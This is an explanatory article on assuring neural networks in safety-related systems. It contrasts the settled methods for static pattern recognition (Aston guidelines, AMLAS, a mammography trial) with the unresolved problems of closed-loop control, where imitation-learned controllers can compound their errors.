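# Neural networks in safety-related systems: why control and monitoring have no agreed design model when static pattern recognition does

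## Static and dynamic uses of neural networks in safety-related systems

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a computer tunes on example data. Engineers use them in equipment whose failure could injure or kill people. Some networks pick out tumours on medical scans, while others steer vehicles, regulate industrial processes or warn hospital staff that a patient is getting worse. The scan task is static because the network maps one input to one output, and the output does not change later inputs. The other tasks are dynamic because they involve something that changes over time. In dynamic control, a network repeatedly computes actions for a process whose next state depends on those actions. In dynamic monitoring, it uses signals collected over time to detect whether a process is becoming unsafe or a patient is getting worse.

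Engineers largely agree on how to build and test neural networks for static pattern recognition. The claim that they have no equivalent method for control and monitoring goes back to a 2001 report for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator.

### Weights, training and generalisation

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The results become the inputs of the next layer. The network as a whole is a single function, *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the input, *w* is the set of all the weights and *y* is the output. For a network that classifies scans, *x* is the list of pixel values and *y* is a score for each possible diagnosis.

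Training sets a network's weights, most often using inputs with known right answers. An algorithm measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers (the "loss"), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. A complex vision network has millions or billions of weights, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). For control tasks, developers often use reinforcement learning instead, in which the network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, usually in simulation.

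A network in service has to generalise, which means performing well on inputs that were not in its training data. Developers estimate how well it does this on a separate test set. The National Academies committee warns that even a network with no errors on its training data is not guaranteed to perform well on new images. Statistical bounds on the error exist, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. A network also cannot be trusted on inputs outside the range its training data cover, and that range is hard to define for images because any two differ in a great many pixels.

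### Safety-related systems, integrity levels and safety cases

A safety-related system is one whose failure, alone or with other failures, could lead to injury, death or serious damage. In DNV's *State of the art for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024), a study of the petroleum sector, the term covers control, monitoring, advisory and planning systems as well as emergency shutdown equipment, because wrong information from an AI system can lead people to make a wrong decision and cause an accident.

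No safety-related system is perfectly safe. Engineers estimate how often each kind of harm might occur and how severe it would be, then try to reduce the risk to a level that society tolerates. The international standard IEC 61508, which many industries have adapted for their own equipment, quantifies this aim. Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* defines the standard's central quantity, safety integrity, as the probability that a system satisfactorily performs its safety functions under all stated conditions within a stated time. The standard divides safety integrity into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The University of Edinburgh's *IEC 61508 development* explains that the standard also separates functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, from functions in frequent or continuous use.

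| Level | Rarely needed: chance of dangerous failure each time | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The National Academies committee gives traffic lights as a possible example of SIL 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4. HSE's guidance page *Control systems* limits designers of a system with no safety rating to claiming no better than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, where SIL 1 begins.

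The IEC (2022), which publishes the standard, explains that safety integrity has to cover both random hardware failures and systematic failures, such as software faults. A neural network's mistakes are mostly systematic. If its weights no longer change, an input that produces a wrong output will produce it every time, so a second copy of the network gives no protection.

The National Academies committee notes that researchers regard a 5% error rate as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image classification test, while safety engineers expect failure rates below 10⁻⁹ from critical subsystems. The figures do not measure quite the same thing, since the first counts errors per image, harmful or not, and the second counts failures over time. But at one image a second, a 5% error rate would produce 180 errors an hour, and something else in the system would have to keep them from causing harm.

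Developers use a safety case to argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. HSE points out that Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them, and so applies to AI as to any other technology. Whoever creates a risk must assess it and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. A company that puts a neural network into a machine must therefore find its own way to show that the machine is safe, unless its field already has a method that assessors accept.

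### A scan, a temperature and a patient

One static use is a network that classifies medical scans as "tumour" or "no tumour". Each scan comes from a different patient, and a wrong output may harm that patient but does not affect the next scan. Developers can therefore evaluate the network by counting its errors on stored scans with known diagnoses.

Now let a network hold a chemical vessel at 80 °C. Control engineers call the vessel the plant, and its condition at a given moment (temperature, pressure, how much liquid it holds) the state. A sensor measures part of the state. The controller, here the network, turns the measurement into an action, such as opening the steam valve by 40%. A few seconds later the sensor takes a new reading, which depends on what the valve did:

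next state = *g*(current state, action, disturbance)

Here *g* represents the physics of the vessel, and the disturbance represents anything else that affects it, such as a cold delivery of raw material. The network is still *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*), but *y* now helps to determine the next *x*, an arrangement called a closed loop. No amount of stored readings can replace the loop, because a different controller would have produced different readings.

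A network that warns of a patient's decline falls between static and dynamic use. Its inputs might be heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure over the past day, and its output is an alarm or silence. The network does not treat the patient, so no loop closes automatically, but the loop is not fully open either, because nurses who respond to an alarm give treatment that changes later signals. Time also matters in a way that it does not for a scan. The same blood pressure may be normal for one patient and the latest point in a six-hour fall for another, and an alarm five minutes before a collapse is far less useful than one two hours before.

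### The 2001 report and the advisory role

Paulo Lisboa wrote *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks* for HSE in 2001. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly cited it as an extensive review of safety-related uses and named medicine, industrial process control and defence as typical areas.

Dynamic uses were under active study when Lisboa wrote. Lennox (2001), in *Industrial application of neural networks*, summarised a two-year investigation of networks for process monitoring and control by the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, the company EDS and 24 international companies based in the UK. Work on how to assess networks had begun with the easier, static uses. Paven (1996), a co-author of assessment guidelines published the following year, limited a thesis on the subject to two types of network that have no memory of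 earlier inputs. The project had no time for the "notoriously difficult problems" raised by recurrent networks, which feed some of their own results back into the next calculation and so suit signals that change over time.

Kurd and Kelly found that industry confined neural networks to advisory roles, where a network could make recommendations but a person or another system decided. They attributed this to the fact that nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument for a larger role. Developers could show good results on test sets, but they had no accepted way to analyse what function a network had learned.

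An advisory role is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because safety then depends on how the person receiving the advice responds. HSE guidance assumes that in a well-designed system an operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best. Of the three example tasks, scan classification and patient monitoring can be done entirely in an advisory role, but temperature control cannot, because a controller that only recommends valve positions leaves someone else to set them.

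Kurd and Kelly went on to set out four criteria that a network should meet before it takes on a more responsible role:

- It represents the intended function correctly, or at least a part of that function whose hazards engineers have identified and dealt with.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that further learning does not spoil an answer that was right before.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, for instance by detecting and suppressing them. (They regard this one as optional, depending on the application.)
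- It does not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the input. Fixed limits on the output, or a separate monitor, might ensure this.

For the first criterion, they think engineers should analyse the network's internal structure as well as test it. They also suggest that developers might let the network learn during development but not in service, which would make the argument easier but give up one of the attractions of a network.

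The criteria were meant for most types of network, but they suit diagnosing the scan better than controlling the vessel. Kurd and Kelly define a hazardous output as one that lies outside a specified set or target function. Engineers can apply that definition to a diagnosis, but it is much harder to apply to a steam valve, where a setting of 40% open may be right at 70 °C and dangerous at 95 °C, and where a series of individually reasonable settings can take the vessel past its limit. Kurd and Kelly later addressed control in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005), which applied a network built from explicit rules and safety constraints to a jet engine.

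In *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, Hessami and Sutherland (2019) described neural networks as entering "real-time executive action" in autonomous vehicles and automated process control, although it was still thought impossible to prove that such systems were acceptably safe.

### What an agreed model would contain

The claim that engineers lack a good model for control and monitoring is ambiguous, because "model" may mean a type of network or a process for developing software. Kurd and Kelly use the first sense when they ask developers to state which model they have chosen, and Paven uses it too. D. M. Rodvold uses the second sense in a 1999 work, cited by Kurd and Kelly, on a "software development process model" for networks in critical applications.

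The difference matters because a type of network can perform very well without giving an assessor any reason to accept it. Kurd and Kelly made this criticism of much of the research of their time. For safety, the more demanding meaning is therefore the useful one, in which an agreed model is an accepted combination of network type, form of requirement, test measure and safety argument for one kind of task. The table shows roughly what has to be decided for each part in the three examples.

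| | Classifying a scan | Holding a temperature | Warning of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network type | How to process a whole image | Whether to include memory of earlier readings | How much of the patient's history to use |
| Form of requirement | Share of tumours found, at a stated rate of false alarms | Temperature stays within limits from every permitted start, despite disturbances | Warning comes early enough to act on, with few false alarms |
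| Test measure | Errors on stored scans with known diagnoses | Behaviour of network and vessel together over many runs | How early true alarms come, and false alarms per patient per day |
| Safety argument | Why the stored scans represent future patients | Why no sequence of actions leads to a dangerous state, or what steps in if one does | Why staff will receive, believe and act on the alarm in time |

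Disagreement about the network type is probably the easiest to tolerate. Two companies can use different networks and still satisfy the same assessor if all three agree on what to require, how to measure it and what counts as a sufficient argument. A successful project, however good its network, does not establish an agreed model if the next team has to argue everything again.

### What British industry reported in 2024

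HSE has since looked at industrial practice again, this time at AI in general. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collected 247 uses in 14 sectors, some from HSE staff and some through an anonymous online survey between August and November 2024. A text-matching program sorted the descriptions into classes, with 84% accuracy on a sample of 100. Health and safety management was the largest class at 25.9%, and much of it involved drafting risk assessments and other documents with language models. Control of plant or equipment made up 21.0%, occupational monitoring 16.2% and maintenance 3.6%. The program could not classify the other 82 uses, about a third of the total.

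Industry reports using neural networks for both pattern recognition and control, but the control class, at 21.0%, covers more than closed-loop control. Some uses in the class clearly do close a loop, such as driverless quarry vehicles and warehouse forklifts. The class also includes the analysis of process data, which need not control anything, and a camera system that stops the bin lift on a refuse lorry when a worker stands in the danger zone. The network's task in the camera system is close to static recognition, yet its output acts directly on the machine rather than advising a person.

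Occupational monitoring also includes both static and dynamic uses. Checking a camera image to see whether someone is wearing a helmet is static recognition, while detecting fatigue from a worker's health data is dynamic monitoring.

The figures are also not a count of neural networks, because the survey covered AI of any kind, and for 23.5% of the computer vision uses the recorded technology was "don't know". Chambers and colleagues also caution that the respondents selected themselves and do not represent industry as a whole. The answers do establish that AI in British workplaces is no longer limited to the advisory role that networks had in Kurd and Kelly's account. Respondents still rely heavily on people, though. They describe mandatory human approval for safety-critical outputs, alongside separate safety systems that use no AI and automatic shutdown when an autonomous machine develops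 a fault. Chambers and colleagues consider the human checks prudent but a possible barrier to full automation, and conclude that more autonomous systems will need assurance beyond these checks.

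## How a static pattern recogniser is designed and accepted

In 1997, Aston University and Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, published an early version of the method that engineers now share. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, covers networks that keep no memory of earlier inputs. These networks either sort an input into a class, as a scan classifier does, or estimate a number from it. Nabney and colleagues estimated that they made up 70–80% of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control.

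An assessor who follows their guidelines checks both that the developers worked in a controlled way and that the finished network passes its tests, since neither check is enough alone. Ordinary software assessment can cover the program that runs the network, which is short and much the same for every task. Everything specific to the task is in the weights, and people cannot read weights as they read code, so the evidence about them has to be statistical. Nabney and colleagues thought statistical evidence might even be an advantage, because safety cases usually set a limit on the probability of failure.

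### From the cost of an error to a check on new inputs

Developers begin by stating what the network is for and how they will measure success. The measure has to reflect the harm each kind of error does, since missing a tumour is worse than sending a healthy patient for another examination. Fischer (1997), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a thesis that continued the Aston project, suggested basing estimates of this harm on the views of experienced medical staff. Paven adds that the specification should list any outputs that could lead the surrounding equipment into an unsafe state.

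Collecting and preparing data can take up to 40% of the development time. The data should come from the conditions in which the network will work, but the natural mix of cases is not always the best one for training. Fischer gives the example of X-ray images of which 1% show a tumour. A network that classified every image as healthy would be right 99% of the time but miss every tumour. Developers therefore train on roughly equal numbers of each class and correct for the distortion afterwards. They also have to clean the data carefully, because Paven points out that readings from a rare fault can look just like measurement errors, and the network needs those readings to learn to recognise the fault.

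Developers then train several models, starting with simple linear ones as a benchmark. They repeat the training from different random starting weights because the algorithm can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even when much better ones exist. They record the random numbers so that an assessor can reproduce the result. Some of the detailed advice from this period is now out of date. Fischer wanted the number of training examples to be at least the number of weights divided by the tolerated error rate, so a network with 1,000 weights and a 5% error limit would need 20,000 examples. At the same error limit, a modern vision network with ten million weights would need 200 million images, but developers routinely manage with far fewer.

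Paven divides the data into three sets: one to train the models, one to choose between them and one to test the chosen model. The second set cannot also serve as the final test, because the chosen model may have scored well on it partly by luck. The test set should contain each kind of input about as often as it will occur in service. If it does not, developers can weight the test examples to correct for the difference.

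For a scan, the network's output is an estimated probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the clinic calls the patient back. Suppose that a network trained on equal numbers of healthy and tumour images gives a scan a 90% probability of tumour. If only 1% of the people screened have a tumour, Bayes' theorem reduces this to

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

If a missed tumour is judged 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it is better to call a patient back whenever the probability of a tumour exceeds 1/51, or about 2%, so the clinic should call this patient back. Developers can change this ratio, or the 1%, without retraining the network. They can also send doubtful cases to a human expert, although Paven notes that this may be impossible when the system has to respond in real time.

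Because a network is unreliable far from its training data, Nabney and colleagues concluded that safety-critical networks need a check for novel inputs in service. One way to do this is to fit a separate statistical model, *p*(*x*), that estimates how dense the training examples are around an input *x*. When *p*(*x*) falls below a chosen limit, the system marks the network's answer as unreliable. This is better than checking each variable's range separately, because an engine's speed and load, for example, may both be within their usual ranges but in a combination that never occurred in training.

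Such a check works best when there are few inputs. Paven imagines dividing the range of each input into ten parts, so that the number of boxes to fill with data grows from ten for one input to ten billion for ten inputs. A high-definition colour video frame has over six million values, so developers must first reduce it to a much smaller set of features. The check will then miss anything novel that those features do not capture.

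### A sleep monitor and an engine's look-up tables

Nabney and colleagues tried the guidelines on two real projects. One was Questar, which Oxford University developed with the company Oxford Instruments to help clinicians diagnose sleep disorders. Its input was an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A person needed about an hour to analyse a night's recording in 30-second steps, while Questar took ten seconds and used one-second steps. The network assigned each second to one of three classes (awake, dreaming sleep or deep sleep), and the program converted the result into a wakefulness score between −1 and 1. The task was static because the network classified each second separately, even though the patient's state was changing.

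The assessors praised the testing. The developers had compared Questar with manual analysis on 7,200 samples, checked it against a second expert and tried it under clinical conditions. But the assessors also found several weaknesses:

- The developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project, and had never asked clinicians what each kind of misclassification would cost.
- They had calculated confidence intervals for the outputs, but the intervals did not generalise to new data.
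- Questar had no check for novel data, although the developers knew that it tended to classify unfamiliar signals as wakefulness.
- Nobody had tested whether different types of EEG recorder gave different results.

Paven also reports that all the data came from young, healthy women. The developers relied on earlier clinical knowledge that age, sex and health do not affect the relevant features of an EEG. Paven counted this among the project's strengths, but Questar was for people with suspected sleep disorders, so an error in that assumption would have affected those patients. Paven thought the developers should have treated Questar as safety-critical, because people with sleep disorders are often drowsy in the daytime and may drive.

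The other project concerned ignition timing and fuel injection in an engine. An engine's computer normally reads these settings from look-up tables, according to speed, load, temperature and other variables. Engineers fill in the tables by tuning a running engine under steady conditions until they are satisfied. Each variable typically has 16 bands, so three variables give 4,096 combinations, and engineers measure only some of them. The computer fills the gaps by interpolating in straight lines between measured points, which leaves kinks in the settings. Aston's network was meant to replace this interpolation with a smooth surface.

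At the time of the assessment, the developers had shown that the idea worked on only part of the problem. They had not ranked their objectives, although the best setting is a compromise between performance, emissions, economy and driveability. They had also assumed, without checking, that measurement noise was equally large everywhere.

The engine network is a static map inside a controlled machine. An assessor can compare the timing and fuel settings it produces with those the engineers measured, one operating point at a time, as one would compare a scan classifier's answers with known diagnoses. But in a running engine those settings affect the speed, which is one of the network's next inputs. Data from steady running do not show how the engine and the network behave together when the driver suddenly accelerates. The guidelines were suited to assessing the map but not this combined behaviour.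 Nabney and colleagues left neural controllers to later work because developers train them quite differently and because closed loops raise questions of stability.

They concluded that assessors could check a carefully developed network about as effectively as conventional software. Two case studies, one of them at an early stage, are weak support for such a general claim, but they do show that the guidelines could uncover specific faults in competent developers' work.

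### How many failure-free trials are enough

Suppose that a network has passed *n* trials without a single failure, and that its true probability of failure per trial is *p*. The chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate below one failure in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 failure-free trials. If one failure occurs, the developers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

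For a function that rarely has to act, the upper limits on the failure rate in IEC 61508 correspond to about 300 failure-free trials for SIL 2, 3,000 for SIL 3 and 30,000 for SIL 4. Running that many trials is feasible if each trial is a stored image. Functions in continuous use are much harder to test, because even the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour would require 300,000 failure-free hours, or about 34 years.

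The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If each of Questar's 7,200 samples was one second long, they covered only two hours of sleep, and neighbouring seconds from one sleeper are very alike, so the effective number of trials may have been far smaller. The rule also assumes that the trials are representative of the inputs the network will receive in service. Three thousand scans from one hospital's machine support a claim about that hospital, and about others only if their machines and patients are similar. Finally, the network must stay the same, so developers who retrain it after a failure have to start counting trials again.

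Fischer proposed calculating a failure rate instead of counting failures. The method applies to a network that estimates a number, such as a temperature, and gives a confidence interval with it. For each input *x*, the interval implies some probability that the true value is dangerous although the whole interval lies in the safe range. Averaging this probability over the inputs expected in service gives

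failure rate = ∫ P(undetected failure | *x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*.

A computer can estimate the integral from any number of randomly generated inputs, without knowing the right answers. Fischer considered the result better founded than the usual estimates for conventional software, but had not yet tried the calculation on an industrial example. The calculation works only if the confidence intervals are right, and Questar's had failed on new data.

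### AMLAS and the stop-sign detector

The method's modern form is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a procedure from the University of York. Developers use it to build a safety case for a single learned component. Each of its six stages has a template argument, which they fill in with their own evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the stages for a network that finds stop signs in video from a driverless car. The example is illustrative and does not record a real vehicle's approval.

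| Stage | What the developers do for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Require it to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of one, to report a false sign in under 1% of frames, and to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| 2. Requirements for the network | Set a minimum accuracy score of 0.90, which must also hold in rain, fog, glare and darkness and when the sign is damaged or half hidden |
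| 3. Data | Collect images of all workable combinations of these conditions, and divide them into sets for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | Adapt a network from a driverless truck, train many candidates and choose the best balance between missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen network, independently of its development, on new and deliberately difficult images |
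| 6. Deployment | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer, and plan how to monitor the network in service |

The car sees each sign in many frames, so a network that misses a sign in 5% of frames may still detect it in time. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign ten times in a row would be about one in ten trillion. The real chance is higher, because a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. Whether a 95% detection rate is safe therefore depends on what the rest of the car does with the detections. This is why Paterson and colleagues begin with the vehicle, its braking distance and its surroundings before turning to the network.

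Some meaning can get lost between the first two stages. The scope is stated in metres and frames, whereas accuracy is scored as mean average precision. This score combines how many real signs the network finds, how many of its reported signs are real and how closely its boxes fit them. Developers cannot conclude from a score of 0.90 alone that the network finds 95% of signs or places them within 1.2 metres, so they have to demonstrate the connection between the score and the scope using their own images.

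At the data stage, developers make the data representative of the conditions in which the system will operate. In the example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not have. They also find too few pictures of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. Covering every combination of conditions is harder. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations, though some cannot occur.

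In the deployment stage, the developers adapt the network to the car's computer, which needs a lighter version with its weights stored less precisely. This version may perform worse than the one they tested, so they have to repeat the verification on the car's own hardware. Once the car is on the road, monitors compare the detector's performance with its requirements, and the car must be able to switch to another component or driving mode if performance falls short.

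AMLAS is now fairly widely used. Engineers have applied it to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and to a wildfire alert system, and England's National Health Service has published its own guidance on using it. AMLAS focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. Paterson and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the extensions that still need work.

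### A randomised trial in breast cancer screening

The methods described so far judge a network mainly by its errors on test data. In breast cancer screening, researchers have also measured what happens to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, a commercial AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%,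 world-first Lancet study shows*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI-supported procedure if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of standard reading.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
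|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI-supported procedure passed. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, despite headlines about a 12% cut, because the confidence interval also includes no change and a modest increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93, a difference of 11 among more than 100,000 women. Interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of this size could not establish whether AI reduces them.

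The statistical evidence for the improvement in sensitivity is stronger. The improvement came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, 29% more according to Lund University, and much less from the small difference in interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and we cannot tell from these results how many. The clearest practical gain is that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, with no sign of worse results.

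MASAI tested a program and radiologists together. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the results do not show that the program could safely read alone. The program's score decided whether a second person would look, so its role was not purely advisory. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says other clinics face few obstacles to adopting the software because they mainly need to connect it to their existing systems. The Aston rules are stricter. Paven advises anyone installing a copy of a network elsewhere to check that the new setting matches the original and, if in doubt, to retrain and retest the network. A clinic with different X-ray machines or a different population would have reason to do the same.

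### Rare cases, changed conditions and deliberate attacks

The order of the steps has hardly changed between the 1997 guidelines and AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues cite another research group's view that safety cases are the emerging consensus in industry and academia. Engineers agree much less about what numbers to use in the steps. The questions that Paterson and colleagues consider open include how to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify, on safety grounds, what the data should contain. Two teams could follow AMLAS and still disagree about whether 0.90 is a safe score.

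Following the method also does not guarantee a safe network, partly because testing can miss rare cases. If a network always fails in a situation that occurs once in 10,000 demands, the chance that 3,000 representative trials include no such situation is about 74%, so the network could pass the test for one failure in 1,000. The claim would be correct, but the network would still be unsafe if its failure in that situation could kill people. Under AMLAS, developers address this by deliberately including many difficult cases in the verification data. The share of errors on such data does not estimate the failure rate in service, so developers also need a representative test or must reweight the results as Paven suggests.

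Conditions also change after the tests. Equipment wears, hospitals buy new scanners and the mix of patients shifts. A novelty check can catch only the changes that make the inputs look unusual. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer system in clinical use for which the developers had applied AMLAS. Use of the system revealed hazards that the original analysis had missed, such as a correct diagnosis of cancer accompanied by a map that marked too little of the diseased tissue. Each image could have been ordinary, so a novelty check would not have helped. The developers had to return to the first stage and reconsider what could cause harm.

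The 3/*n* rule does not hold under deliberate attack, because it assumes that inputs arise without regard to the network's weaknesses, and an attacker looks for those weaknesses. An attacker can make a network classify an image wrongly by changing it slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. A network that has passed a million random trials may therefore fail on the first input designed to fool it. For some networks, engineers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer for a given image. Paterson and colleagues note that these proofs do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses, and that a mathematically convenient limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel, may not correspond to anything that matters on the road.

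## What a feedback loop does to a network's errors

The static method relies on a test set that resembles what the network will receive in service. Developers of a temperature controller cannot collect one in advance, because the readings depend on the network's weights. If the network opens the steam valve slightly too far, the next reading is 82 °C instead of 80 °C, and if it also responds badly to 82 °C, the following reading is even further off. Retraining the network changes the readings again.

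Recordings of a skilled human operator do not solve this problem, because they contain thousands of readings near 80 °C and very few from the situations the operator prevented. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that ordinary training and testing assume independent examples from one fixed source. In a closed loop, the source depends on the network's own outputs. Each error affects later inputs, so errors tend to occur in runs.

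### A small error that grows

Let *x* be the distance of a process from its target and *u* the controller's action. Suppose that the process obeys

*x*(*t*+1) = 1.2*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*).

With no control, the deviation *x* grows by 20% at each step. A good controller applies *u* = −0.5*x*, which reduces the deviation to 0.7*x* at each step, so it soon dies away. Suppose a network trained to imitate this controller has learned *u* = −0.15*x* instead. As long as *x* stays between −0.1 and 0.1, the network's output differs from the controller's by at most 0.035.

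The network looks even better when tested on a recording of the good controller. The recorded deviations start at 0.01 and shrink to 0.007, then 0.0049, and after ten steps the network's error on them is below 0.0001. But when the network is in control, a deviation of *x* becomes 1.2*x* − 0.15*x* = 1.05*x* at the next step. The deviation grows by 5% at each step, so if it starts at 0.01, it passes 0.1 on the 48th step.

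| Controller's output | Largest error for *x* between −0.1 and 0.1 | Deviation multiplies each step by | Result from a start of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5*x* (the good controller) | 0 | 0.70 | Dies away |
| −0.15*x* | 0.035 | 1.05 | Passes 0.1 on step 48 |
| −0.85*x* | 0.035 | 0.35 | Dies away faster |

The last row describes a second network whose errors are as large as the first one's but in the opposite direction. A test that measures only the size of the errors cannot distinguish the two. They affect the plant differently because the deviation shrinks only if the controller's output lies between −0.2*x* and −2.2*x*. Those limits follow from the factor of 1.2, which is not in a list of inputs and correct outputs.

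The order of the errors matters too. Suppose the good controller's output is wrong by 0.01 at every step. If the error always has the same sign, the deviation settles at 0.01/0.3, or about 0.033. If the sign alternates, the deviation swings between about −0.006 and 0.006. The errors are the same size in both cases, but the deviation is more than five times as large when the sign stays the same.

### How fast errors can compound

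Ross and Bagnell studied a controller that imitates an expert for *T* steps. On the states that the expert visits, it makes a mistake with probability *ε*. Each step costs between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). If a mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected extra cost would be *εT*. But a mistake may take the process to a state that is not in the training data, where the network may go on making mistakes until the end. A mistake at the first step can then spoil *T* steps, one at the second step *T* − 1, and so on. The total is

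*ε*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) ≈ *εT*²/2.

Ross and Bagnell proved that the extra cost is at most *εT*². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) add in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some problems it does grow with the square of *T*. With *ε* = 0.0001 and *T* = 1,000, which is 100 seconds at ten steps a second, the linear formula gives an extra cost of 0.1 and the bound gives 100, out of a possible 1,000. A network that is right on 99.99% of recorded inputs might therefore spend a tenth of its time in a bad state.

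Ross and colleagues also describe when growth stays linear. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most *c*, and developers measure *ε* on the states that the network itself visits, the total extra cost is at most *cεT*. To collect such states, they proposed the DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm. The network runs, the expert supplies the right action for each state the network reached, and the developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the network and repeat. On a real machine, this puts an unfinished network in control. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) reduces the danger by collecting data only with steering networks that have already passed a stability check.

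Counting mistakes makes sense when the controller chooses between a few options, such as opening or closing a valve. But a steering angle is continuous, and a network almost never gets it exactly right, so its mistake rate is nearly 100% and the bound is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) therefore analysed the size of the errors, and found that they grow exponentially in the worst case.

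Simchowitz and colleagues studied methods that learn only from an expert's demonstrations and produce a smooth, deterministic controller that reacts to the current state alone. For every such method, there is a problem in which the error in operation grows at least in proportion to 1.05^*H* over *H* steps, up to a fixed ceiling, although the error on the expert's own data can be small. This factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result is surprising because the plants are stable under the expert's control and even without control, when any disturbance dies away by itself.

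The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own plant stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell which plant the network will control. A controller that imitates the data well is unstable on one of the plants, while a controller that did nothing would be stable on both but would imitate the data poorly. If the plant may be unstable without control, as in the scalar example, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth, whatever type of controller it produces.

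These theorems show that, in some control problems, a network with a small error on recorded data can have a large error in operation. Controlling a particular chemical vessel may well not be one of those problems, but an assessor cannot conclude from a small error on recorded data alone that the error in operation will be small. The assessor also needs to know something more about the plant, the data or the controller.

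### Conditions that stop the growth

One sufficient condition is that the plant and the network together form a stable system, in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error in operation is then at most a fixed multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the run. In the scalar example, the system multiplies deviations by 0.7 at each step, so the multiple is 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, and the constant error of 0.01 led to a deviation of 0.033. Engineers can sometimes prove stability, but they usually need a model of the plant to do it.

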